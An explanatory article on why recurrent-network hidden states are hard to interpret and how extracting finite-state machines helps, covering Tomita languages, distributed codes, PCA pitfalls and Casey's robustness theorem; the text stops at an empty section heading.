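# Why the hidden states of recurrent networks are hard to read, and how extracting discrete states helps

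## What is a recurrent network's hidden state, and what is a finite-state machine?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the letters of a text or the readings of a sensor, one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. This memory, called the hidden state, is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that holds everything the network retains about the past. Training determines how the numbers behave, and no engineer assigns them meanings, so printing them usually does not reveal what the network remembers.

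State extraction is one response to this problem. It builds a finite-state machine that imitates the trained network. A finite-state machine has finitely many states and explicit rules for moving between them. The survey *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the goal as finding models that "mimic the network to a satisfactory degree" while being more transparent, and it dates active work on the problem to the early 1990s.

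### The hidden state

Write x(t) for the input at step t and h(t) for the hidden state after that input. Two rules then describe any recurrent network:

h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1))

y(t) = o(h(t))

The update rule g combines the old hidden state with the new input to give the next hidden state. The output rule o turns the current hidden state h(t) into an output y(t). Training adjusts the weights inside g and o, and afterwards the same two rules apply at every step. The past affects the output only through h(t), so if two input histories lead to exactly the same vector, the same later inputs will produce the same outputs.

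The output might be a prediction of the next letter, an action for a robot, or a yes-or-no classification of the whole sequence. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) call a system that does the last of these an "RNN-acceptor". It consists of a recurrent network and a component that classifies the network's state as accept or reject.

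Recurrent networks differ mainly in g. A simple recurrent network, or Elman network, multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each sum into a fixed range such as 0 to 1. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network also carries a second vector, the cell, and uses gates (learned values between 0 and 1) to control how much of the cell to erase, overwrite and pass on. Its hidden state, meaning everything it carries forward, is both vectors together. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network also uses gates, but it carries only one vector and has fewer weights than an LSTM.

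Each component of the hidden state is a unit, so a network with d units has a d-dimensional state space. The networks in the early experiments described below had between 3 and 15 units. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) used a single-layer GRU with 100 units on problems of similar difficulty. Networks for speech or text often have several hundred units or more.

### The finite-state machine

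The simplest machine of interest here is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, which reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, give the standard definition, a list of five parts (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is the alphabet, a finite set of input symbols.
- δ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol.
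- q₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is the set of accepting states.

The machine starts in q₀, applies δ once for each symbol in the string, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. A DFA's language is the set of strings it accepts, and any language that some DFA accepts is regular.

A Moore machine generalises the DFA by attaching an output to every state. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) defines it by replacing the set F with an output alphabet and a function from states to outputs. A DFA is a Moore machine with only two outputs, accept and reject. Moore machines suit networks that control something, because each state can output an action.

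Michalenko and colleagues describe a recurrent acceptor with five parts that correspond to those of a DFA: a set H of possible hidden states, the same alphabet, the trained update rule, an initial hidden state, and the set of hidden states that the network accepts. Unlike the DFA's set of states, H is continuous. Two hidden states can lie close together or far apart, and there may be others between them, whereas the states of a DFA are labels with no distance between them.

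### A running example

Most research on extraction uses a set of seven small regular languages named after Tomita, whose 1982 paper *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* described a search procedure, unrelated to neural networks, that modifies a finite automaton until it accepts all the positive sample strings and none of the negative ones. The definitions vary slightly between papers. Those below follow *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), with a and b as the two symbols. The last column gives the number of states in the smallest complete DFA, including any dead state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance.

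| No. | Strings in the language | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 2 |
| 2 | The pair ab, repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | An odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 5 |
| 4 | No three a's in a row | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | The numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder on division by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Some b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any group may be empty) | 5 |

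These languages appeal to researchers because the correct DFA is known. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) points out that an extraction is hard to judge with real-world data, because we may not know which DFA generated the data, or whether any did.

The running example is the fifth language, with 0 and 1 as the symbols. A string belongs to it if it contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and zero counts as even. (*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) credits this wording to Giles and colleagues in 1990.) To recognise the language, a device needs to keep track of whether the count of 0s so far is odd and whether the count of 1s is odd. There are four possible combinations, and each needs its own state.

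| State | 0s so far | 1s so far | On reading 0, go to | On reading 1, go to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | even | even | B | C | accept |
| B | odd | even | A | D | reject |
| C | even | odd | D | A | reject |
| D | odd | odd | C | B | reject |

Given the string 0110, the machine starts in A. The first 0 moves it to B, the first 1 to D, the second 1 back to B, and the final 0 back to A. The machine accepts the string because A is an accepting state. This is the correct result, since the string has two 0s and two 1s.

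The language is small but not easy, because changing any single symbol of an accepted string produces a string that the machine must reject. A network therefore has to keep track of every symbol. In language 1, by contrast, a string is rejected once it contains a b, whatever follows. In the experiments with a 100-unit GRU, extraction produced the correct DFA for languages 1 to 4 and 7 but not for 5 and 6, although the network classified about 97% of strings correctly.

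### Equivalent states, minimisation and fidelity

Two states are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. No two states in the table above are equivalent, and at most one more symbol is enough to tell any two apart. A is the only accepting state, so it differs from the others before any more input is read. Reading a 0 leads to A from B but not from C or D, and reading a 1 leads to A from C but not from D.

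Now suppose the task were only to check for an even number of 1s. The same transitions would still work, with A and B both accepting. But A and B would now be equivalent, because they differ only in the count of 0s, which no longer affects any output. C and D would be equivalent for the same reason. Merging each pair leaves two states, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. An undated page from the Technion uses this example to introduce extraction.

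Minimisation removes every state that no input can reach and merges equivalent states until no two are equivalent. The resulting machine accepts the same strings as the original. Every regular language has exactly one minimal DFA, apart from the names of its states, which gives researchers a fixed reference for comparing machines. Two machines that look different accept the same language exactly when they have the same minimal DFA.

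An extracted machine also needs a score. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the network:

fidelity = (test strings on which machine and network agree) / (all test strings)

Accuracy, unlike fidelity, measures how well the network or the extracted machine matches the true language. If a network has learned the fifth Tomita language wrongly, a machine with high fidelity should reproduce its mistakes, which is what someone who wants to know what the network does needs.

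### What the network has in place of states

Here is the run on 0110 again, this time beside the hidden states of a three-unit network. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Read so far | DFA state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| 0 | B | (0.91, 0.13, 0.42) |
| 01 | D | (0.22, 0.87, 0.78) |
| 011 | B | (0.84, 0.20, 0.31) |
| 0110 | A | (0.37, 0.29, 0.90) |

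The middle column shows what the DFA has retained at each point, while the right-hand column is five lists of decimals that are hard to interpret without it. The DFA visits A and B twice each. The two vectors for B are similar but unequal, and the two for A are far apart. The vectors alone don't show whether either difference affects what the network will do later, and a longer string only adds more rows. Good test performance doesn't help much either, because a network can get every test string right and still have learned a language that differs from the intended one on other strings.

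### How researchers came to compare the two

The comparison began in cognitive science. Jeffrey Elman introduced the simple recurrent network in 1988. That same year, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained one on strings from a finite-state grammar and looked at how its hidden states grouped together, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*.

*Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) gives the fuller account. Each of the five letters in its grammar appeared in two places, with different letters allowed next, so the current letter alone was not enough to predict the next one. A network with three hidden units was trained on 60,000 strings to predict the next letter, then tested on 70,000 random strings. A string counted as accepted if the network had predicted each of its letters as a legal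 continuation. The network made no errors, but only 0.3% of the strings were grammatical, so a device that rejected everything would have agreed with it on 99.7% of them. Any fidelity score based on random strings can mislead in the same way, which makes the paper's other two tests useful. The network also accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings, and it predicted every step correctly on strings of more than 100 letters.

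They then recorded the hidden states and ran a cluster analysis, which groups vectors by similarity. The groups matched the nodes of the grammar, but vectors within a group divided further by the path the string had taken to the node, a detail that a DFA would discard. The match with the nodes appeared only when units were scarce. Networks with more units than they needed could pass the same tests without hidden states that clearly separated the nodes. The extra detail about the path was sometimes useful. When the researchers capped strings at eight letters, a network with 15 units used small differences of this kind to tell whether the string had room to continue.

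Computer scientists took up the comparison from the side of formal languages. Giles, Sun and colleagues, in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*, reported in 1990 that a recurrent network easily learned to simulate a DFA. Their networks were second-order, meaning that the update multiplies each hidden unit by each input before weighting and adding:

hᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t) xₖ(t+1) )

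Here σ is the squashing function and W holds the weights. If each symbol has its own input and exactly one input is on at a time, each symbol effectively has its own weight matrix, much as it has its own column in a DFA's transition table.

Soon afterwards, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted machines from trained networks. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, they had a program generate a random ten-state DFA, which they did not look at, and trained networks of 6 and 10 units on 1,000 of its strings. They then extracted machines from the networks by dividing each unit's range into equal intervals. Some settings produced machines of more than 100 states, but one ten-state machine kept recurring across networks and settings. They chose it as their guess, and it turned out to be the hidden DFA. The networks still made errors, usually on fewer than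 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Because the extracted machine classified those strings correctly, its fidelity to the networks was usually above 99% but not perfect.

*Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) is the journal paper on this line of work. Watrous and Kuhn demonstrated their own extraction method around the same time in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

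### Recurrent models today

Transformers, which look back over the stored input instead of compressing it into a vector of fixed size, have since displaced LSTM and GRU networks in most work on language. Recurrent networks keep one clear advantage, which is that the computation per step does not grow with the length of the sequence. In *Yggdrasil*, Santoni (2026) lists base-by-base modelling of DNA, byte-level compression and running models on personal devices as tasks where symbols arrive one at a time and constant computation per step is valuable.

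Many of the newer recurrent designs, among them Mamba and DeltaNet, use an update that is linear in the previous state. This lets a computer process all positions of a training sequence in parallel. Fishell and colleagues give the classic form, the state-space model:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t+1)

y(t) = C h(t)

A, B and C are matrices (the letters have nothing to do with the states in the table above). In this form, an input adds the same vector whatever the current state is. A DFA's transition, however, depends on both the state and the symbol. In the running example, reading a 1 must move the machine to C if it is in A, and to A if it is in C. Fishell and colleagues prove that a state-space model can still reproduce any Moore machine exactly. Their proof assigns each state its own coordinate and redefines the input as a pair containing the current state and the symbol. The result is limited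 because whatever supplies the input must already have access to the current state. When trained on machines from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark for automatically synthesised controllers, the models needed orders of magnitude more data than classical algorithms for learning automata, and they failed to learn the state structure.

Mamba and its relatives let the matrices vary with the input, which helps, but Santoni still found gaps when he tested networks on five tasks that require exact tracking of a discrete state. One task was parity, which means tracking whether a count is even or odd. The running example requires two such counts. LSTM and GRU networks solved all five tasks, while the best existing design that trains in parallel solved four.

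## Why does a hidden state become harder to read as units are added?

A network can track a discrete state perfectly and still store it in numbers that nobody can interpret. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) attribute this difficulty to memory vectors that are continuous and high-dimensional and that change through complex gates. Adding units makes the state harder to read in several ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

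### One memory, many sets of coordinates

A network for the running example could have two units, p and q, one for each count. Both units start at 1. Reading a 0 flips the sign of p, reading a 1 flips the sign of q, and the network accepts if p + q is greater than 1. Someone who printed p during a few runs would see that it tracks the 0s.

Now define two new units, u = (p + q)/2 and v = (p − q)/2.

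| DFA state | (p, q) | (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| C | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A second network can run on u and v directly. When it reads a 1, it swaps the two values. When it reads a 0, it swaps them and flips both signs. It accepts if u is greater than 1/2. It gives the same answer as the first network on every string, but neither of its units represents either count. For example, if u is 0, one of the two counts is odd, but v is needed to determine which. Researchers call this a distributed code, in which each fact is represented by a pattern across several units and each unit helps represent several facts.

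We can rewrite any recurrent network in new coordinates if we also rewrite g and o to compensate, but this freedom matters only if the rewritten network still has the same architecture. A linear network always does. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag) states the classical result that, for any invertible matrix T, replacing A with T⁻¹AT, B with T⁻¹B and C with CT gives a network that still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. There are infinitely many such changes of basis, so the individual coordinates of a linear network have no special standing. This applies to the classic state-space model from the previous section. If a design also requires A to be diagonal with distinct diagonal entries, we can only reorder and rescale the coordinates.

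A squashing function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, removes most of this freedom. It acts on each unit separately, and the tanh of a mixture of two units is not the same mixture of their tanhs. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag studied networks that have an update of this type and a linear output, and that start with every unit at zero. They proved that, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights, two such networks with identical behaviour have the same number of units and differ only in the order of the units and in sign flips. With n units there are 2ⁿ × n! such rearrangements, which is 48 for three units and about 10 million for eight. The theorem does not cover LSTM or GRU networks, but their gates also act unit by unit, so an arbitrary change of basis will not generally fit their update rules either.

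Even reordering the units matters in practice, because unit 17 in one network may not correspond to unit 17 in another. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore compares recurrent weights with a measure that ignores how the units are numbered.

The units of a tanh network don't have to mean anything. The theorem applies to networks whose outputs are numerically identical on every input. An acceptor only has to get the yes-or-no answer right, so networks with quite different weights can accept the same language. The theorem also doesn't imply that training tends to produce a network that stores one fact per unit.

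### What researchers have found in single units

Some units are readable. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. Their single-layer networks had between 64 and 512 cells. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next line break, so it effectively measured the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as the indentation deepened. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100.

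Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a network with 4,096 units that learned to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. A threshold on one of those units classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier that used all 4,096 reached 92.88%. When the researchers held that unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews, the reviews usually had the matching tone. They call it an open question why the network stored sentiment so cleanly, and suggest that gates which act on each unit separately may encourage it.

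Finding units like this by eye or by checking them against labelled data doesn't show whether the network relies on them. Ablation tests this by setting a unit to zero and measuring how performance changes. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated all 1,300 units of an LSTM one at a time and tested whether it still preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Two units stood out. Ablating one reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance, on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and verb. Ablating the other reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural.

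However, removing any single unit did no such damage when the subject and verb were close together. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all the units except the two special ones, and it could still recover the subject's number for several words, until the next noun overwrote it. The network therefore stored the subject's number in two ways, in a pair of dedicated units for long distances and in a distributed code for short ones, so an account based only on the two units would be correct but incomplete.

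The long-distance result seems to hold for more than one network. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) repeated the procedure on 20 Italian networks, this time for grammatical gender. Removing only 3 of the 1,300 units lowered average accuracy in the two hard conditions to 56% and 52%.

The sentiment and grammar studies succeeded in finding units for concepts the researchers already had in mind and could test with labelled examples. Such a search will miss a unit that tracks something nobody has thought of. Ablating one unit at a time also misses any fact that two units each store, because either unit can make up for the loss of the other. Larger networks have more room to duplicate information and to spread it across units.

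### How fast the number of views grows

If single units are not enough, the next step is to plot them in pairs. A network with d units has d(d−1)/2 pairs. A coarser approach is to split each unit's range into "low" and "high" and note which combination the hidden state falls into. This divides the state space into 2^d regions.

| Units | Pairwise scatter plots | Cells with each unit cut in two |
|---|---|---|
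| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 28 | 256 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 512 | 130,816 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

At ten seconds per plot, a person would need about three and a half hours to look at every pair of units in the 50-unit network and about 363 hours for the 512-unit network. If the 512-unit network is an LSTM, its state has 1,024 numbers, and the number of plots rises to 523,776.

The number of cells grows much faster, but it overstates the problem in one respect, because a network visits very few of them. Running all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols from a two-letter alphabet through a 50-unit network produces at most 65,535 different hidden states, so at least 99.99999999% of the cells stay empty. But we don't know beforehand which cells will be occupied, and if the visited states are well spread out, hardly any two will share a cell. The table of cells is then about as long as the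 list of vectors it was supposed to summarise. Extraction methods that divide every unit's range separately have the same problem.

### What a flat picture can hide

Researchers usually compress the hidden states into two dimensions and plot the result, rather than look through every pair of units. The standard tool is principal component analysis. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

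The weakness of this method is that a direction with little variance can still decide what the network does. Take the simpler task from the previous section, which is to accept strings with an even number of 1s, and a made-up network with three units. Unit 1 records the latest symbol (1 for a 1, −1 for a 0) and unit 2 records the symbol before it. Unit 3 records what the task needs: it is 0.2 after an even number of 1s and −0.2 after an odd number. The network accepts if unit 3 is positive. These are its hidden states after each string of three symbols:

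| String | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | accept |
| 100 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | reject |
| 001 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | reject |
| 101 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | accept |
| 010 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | reject |
| 110 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | accept |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | accept |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | reject |

The variance is 1 for each of the first two units and 0.04 for the third, so the first two principal components span units 1 and 2. Plotting the eight hidden states on these components puts them at four points, each shared by one state that accepts and one that rejects. The two states at each point swap answers if another 1 arrives, so they also differ in what they will do next. The plot therefore loses all the information the task depends on, even though it captures 98% of the total variance.

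In this example, someone who also looked at unit 3 would find the answer, but sometimes looking at units one or two at a time is not enough. Suppose three units each take the values 1 and −1, in all eight combinations, and later behaviour depends on the sign of their product. In a plot of any two units, each of the four points again contains one state of each kind. Even side by side, the three pairwise plots don't show how the units determine behaviour, because it depends on all three values together.

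### When distance stops helping

The distance between hidden states can also become less informative as units are added. A computer can use this distance to compare hidden states without drawing them, for example by treating two states as the same memory if they are close together.

Suppose that two hidden states are random and that all their values are independent draws from the same distribution. The squared distance between them is a sum of d terms, one for each unit:

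D² = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²

The squared distance between two hidden states is a sum of d terms, one for each unit. If the terms are independent and each has mean m and standard deviation s (both finite, with m above zero), the sum has mean d × m and standard deviation √d × s. The spread relative to the mean is s/(m√d), which shrinks towards zero as d grows. For unit values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this ratio is about 68% with 3 units, 42% with 8, 17% with 50 and 5% with 512. As units are added to a fixed number of states, a state's nearest and farthest neighbours end up at almost the same distance from it.

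Irrelevant units can therefore easily hide the effect of a relevant one. Suppose one unit encodes the fact we care about and differs by 1 between two states, while every other unit varies at random as before. With 3 units, the two irrelevant ones add about 0.33 to the squared distance, give or take 0.28, so the extra 1 usually stands out. With 512 units, the irrelevant ones add about 85, give or take 4.5, so the extra 1 is too small to distinguish from random variation.

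Trained networks often don't meet these conditions. Their units do not vary independently, and they may move together so that the hidden state varies mostly along a few directions. If the hidden states form tight groups that lie far apart, distance remains useful with any number of units. The result depends on how many directions vary more or less independently, which is at most the number of units.

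Even in a small network, you can't tell from the distance between two hidden states whether the difference affects the network's answers. In the table above, the states for 000 and 100 are only 0.4 apart but get opposite answers. The states for 000 and 011 are about 2.8 apart but lead to the same answers whatever inputs follow.

### What later inputs reveal

The meaning of a hidden state for behaviour depends on what the network will do after it. The definition of equivalent states reflects this, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) applies the same test to strings, calling it the Nerode relation. The test does not involve vectors, units or distances. Plotting a hidden state does not show how the network will respond to every continuation, so we have to run the network onward from that state to find out. Over a two-letter alphabet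 there are 2,047 continuations of up to ten symbols, counting the empty one, and even if two states agree on all of them, they may differ on the eleventh symbol.

The grammar units show how long such an effect can take to appear. In "the boy near the car greets the guy", the unit for singular subjects picks up its value at "boy". Its gates then keep "car" from overwriting the value and release it when the network has to predict the verb. The value is already in the hidden state at "near", but its main effect appears only a few words later. A researcher who recorded hidden states and outputs only at "near" would have little reason to single out this unit from the other 1,299.

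Research comparing whole networks also supports looking at sequences of hidden states rather than snapshots. The Kempner Institute reports that comparing how hidden states move over time has identified differences relevant to behaviour more effectively than methods based on geometry alone. This is evidence about telling networks apart, which is easier than explaining what one of them remembers.

### What if the visited states fill only a few dimensions?

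A network with hundreds of units may use only a small part of its state space, in which case the counts above greatly overstate the difficulty of reading it. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) tested this in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, using networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as adding a song to a playlist. They ran the test sentences through networks with 20 units, collected all the hidden states and counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance. GRU and simple recurrent networks needed four, and LSTM networks needed five.

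Four components make only 6 pairwise plots and 16 cells, compared with 190 plots and over a million cells for twenty units. Distances between states are also less likely to lose their meaning when the states vary mainly in four directions. In these networks, the states formed separate clusters, one for each type of request. Earlier research on text classification, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues build on, also found hidden states close to low-dimensional attractors. For some tasks, the shape of the attractor is itself a good explanation.

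Still, the result may not hold for every task, because choosing one of seven labels at the end of a short request requires much less memory than predicting every next word of a book. The number of dimensions depended on the task and also on the kind of recurrent cell, the number of units and the size of the layer that encodes the words. Earlier theory suggested six dimensions for seven types of request, but the networks often used fewer.

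Reducing the state to a few dimensions also doesn't explain what the memory contains. Each principal component is generally a mixture of all the units and has no label, so the coordinates still have to be interpreted, although there are four instead of twenty. The components describe only the states that the test sentences produced, and unusual inputs may produce states that they don't capture. Common inputs also contribute more to the variance than rare ones, so the discarded 5% may include a distinction that the network needs only occasionally. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found that the clusters for rare request types degraded on a second data set, where nearly 74% of the examples were of one type.

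We can test whether the discarded directions matter by replacing each hidden state with its low-dimensional version, letting the network continue from there and comparing its outputs with the original ones. In the three-unit example, two components comfortably pass the 95% threshold. But keeping only these components sets unit 3 to zero at every step, and the network can no longer distinguish an even number of 1s from an odd number.

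## When may many continuous states be treated as one discrete state?

We can safely merge several hidden states into one discrete state if no later input can reveal a difference between them. We can't try every later input, but we can divide the state space into regions and check two conditions on a single step of the network. If both hold, all the states in each region are equivalent.

### Two conditions on a partition

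Call the regions X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. They must not overlap, and they must meet these conditions:

- **Output condition:** all hidden states in a region give the same output.
- **Transition condition:** for each region and each input symbol, the update rule g sends every hidden state in the region into the same next region.

If the machine moves from state j to state i on reading s, the transition condition is g(Xⱼ, s) ⊆ Xᵢ, where g(Xⱼ, s) is the set of all hidden states the network can produce by reading s from a state in Xⱼ. The definition in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* has this form. It also requires the network's initial hidden state to lie in the region of the machine's start state, and it allows parts of the state space to belong to no region.

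The conditions are enough to make any two hidden states in the same region equivalent. If both states receive the same string, the transition condition ensures that they share a region after the first symbol, and therefore after every later symbol. The output condition ensures that they give the same output at each step. This holds for strings of any length, as equivalence requires.

We can try this on the running example by grouping its four DFA states in different ways.

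| Regions | Output condition | Transition condition |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B, C, D} | met | fails: a 0 leads from B to A, but from C to D |
| {A, B}, {C, D} | fails: A accepts, B rejects | met |
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | met | met |

We get the partition in the top row by looking only at the network's answers. A machine built on it needs two arrows labelled 0 out of the rejecting state, one to A and one back to the rejecting state. This machine is nondeterministic, meaning the same state and symbol can lead to more than one next state, so we can't use it to predict whether the network will accept after the 0.

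In a real network, each letter stands for a set of vectors. The two-unit network from the previous section stored the counts in the signs of p and q and accepted if p + q was greater than 1. Suppose its values are no longer exactly 1 and −1. Let region A contain the states where p and q are both above 0.5, and region B those where p is below −0.5 and q is above 0.5, with C and D defined in the same way. The network accepts every state in A because p + q is greater than 1 there. It accepts none in the other three regions, because at least one unit is below −0.5 and neither can exceed 1. Reading a 0 flips the sign of p, which carries all of A into B and all of B into A. The other transitions work in the same way, so both conditions hold. States with p or q between −0.5 and 0.5 belong to no region, and the network never enters them from any of the four regions.

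A partition that fails the transition condition also shows where to cut next. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, start with one accepting and one rejecting region, cut each region wherever the same symbol leads to different regions, and repeat. In the running example, one round is enough because B, C and D can be distinguished by reading one more symbol. They prove that once every transition has a single destination, the cutting stops and the machine accepts exactly the same strings as the network. The cutting never stops if the network's language is not regular.

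Both conditions apply to every point in a region, whereas an experiment records only finitely many points. Recorded states can therefore show that a partition breaks a condition, but not that it meets both. Proving that it does requires using the update rule, as the argument about p and q did.

### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a trained network must have a partition of this kind if it recognises a regular language robustly. "Robustly" means that the network still classifies every string correctly when noise shifts its hidden state at each step by any amount up to some fixed limit ε. The state space of such a network must contain separate regions that correspond to the states of the language's minimal DFA.

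Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000) restate the theorem in more detail in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*. Each region is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and has an interior, meaning it contains at least a small ball. The region for a DFA state can consist of all the hidden states from which the network gives the same answers as the DFA does from that state.

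The p and q network is not robust to noise if its update only flips signs, because any error carries over in full to the next step. Noise that moves both units 0.01 towards zero at each step can take them from 1 to 0.5 in 50 steps. The sum p + q is then no longer greater than 1, so the network can start to reject strings that it should accept.

Under a modified update, a 0 replaces p with −tanh(2p) and q with tanh(2q), while a 1 replaces p with tanh(2p) and q with −tanh(2q). If p is at least 0.5 from zero, its new value is at least 0.76 from zero. Noise of up to 0.26 per step still leaves p at least 0.5 from zero, so it never pushes p into the wrong region, however long the string is. The same is true of q. The update stretches differences near zero, which keeps the regions apart, and shrinks differences within a region, which reduces errors.

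To see why any robust network must have such regions, suppose that the noise also acts on the initial state. For each state of the minimal DFA, let its set contain all the hidden states that the noisy network can reach on strings that lead the DFA to that state. Suppose the sets for two different DFA states shared a hidden state h. Because the DFA is minimal, some continuation is accepted from one of these DFA states and rejected from the other. But if no further noise occurs, the network always gives the same answer to that continuation from h, so it would get one of the two strings wrong. A robust network gets none wrong, so the sets can't overlap.

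The collections also meet both conditions. All the states in a collection give the same output because the network always answers correctly. Reading one more symbol leads from the collection for one DFA state into the collection for the next DFA state because of how we defined the collections. Each collection has an interior because the noise can move the hidden state to any point within ε of where the update rule put it.

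This argument also implies a limit on how many states a noisy network can have. Suppose the noise can shift each unit by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each collection then contains a cube with sides of length 0.2. With noise included, the units of a tanh network range from −1.1 to 1.1, so there is room for at most 11 such cubes with one unit, 121 with two and 11^d with d. A network with a fixed number of units can therefore recognise only regular languages under this kind of noise. Casey (1996) states this as a corollary, but the proof was technically incorrect. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) gives a corrected proof.

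The theorem also constrains how the hidden state moves. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues explain that if the minimal DFA has a loop (a symbol that leads from a state back to itself), a robust network must have an attractor for that symbol. They trained networks with two or three recurrent units and presented one symbol repeatedly. When the machine had a loop, the hidden state settled at a single point inside the matching region, and when the machine cycled through several states, it settled into an orbit that visited their regions in turn. The tanh version of the running example behaves the same way. On a long run of 0s, p alternates between values close to 0.96 and −0.96, while q settles near one of the two.

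### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The noise must have an upper limit. This is reasonable to assume for a network on a digital computer, where the main source of noise is rounding, and Tiňo and colleagues report that Casey justified the assumption on these grounds. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and Maass and Sontag proved in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that recurrent networks with such noise can't recognise many of the regular languages. Intuitively, at each step there is some chance that the noise moves the state from one region to any other. Over a long enough string, such a jump becomes almost certain, and in the running example a single jump is enough to make the count wrong.

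The regions in the theorem don't have to look like clusters. A region may consist of several separate pieces, and two regions may interlock. The hidden states of Blair and Pollack's network for the fifth Tomita language looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters, yet their method extracted a machine with seven states. The correct DFA has four. Their method never separates equivalent states, so the extra states imply that the network had learned a slightly different language from the intended one, and the theorem applies to the language the network recognises.

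The hidden state doesn't have to stay in one region either. In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud studies a stricter guarantee, that the hidden state enters a single set and stays there whatever input follows. He proves that only languages whose DFA has an absorbing accepting state, one it never leaves once entered, can have this guarantee. The running example has no such state, because every symbol moves the DFA to a different state. Bugaud's result is compatible with Casey's theorem, which allows the hidden state to move between regions as long as all the states in a region move together to the next region.

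The most important open question is whether a given trained network is robust. Blair and Pollack trained networks with two units on Tomita's original sample strings, then applied their cutting procedure on grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. If a network's language is regular, the size of the extracted machine should level off as the grid gets finer. For the second language, whose correct DFA has three states, the machine grew from 341 states to 881. The machines for the third and seventh languages also kept growing, and none of these three networks became regular even after 10,000 passes through the training data.

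On the fourth language, the network classified all its training strings correctly after 371 passes, but the procedure produced machines with up to 2,564 states. After one more pass, which moved the weights by a distance of only 0.004, the procedure stopped at the correct DFA with four states. Good performance on the training strings therefore doesn't show that a finite partition exists. Blair and Pollack point out that Tomita's sample sets are sparse and that fuller sets might lead networks towards regular languages.

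### Kolen's objection from chaos

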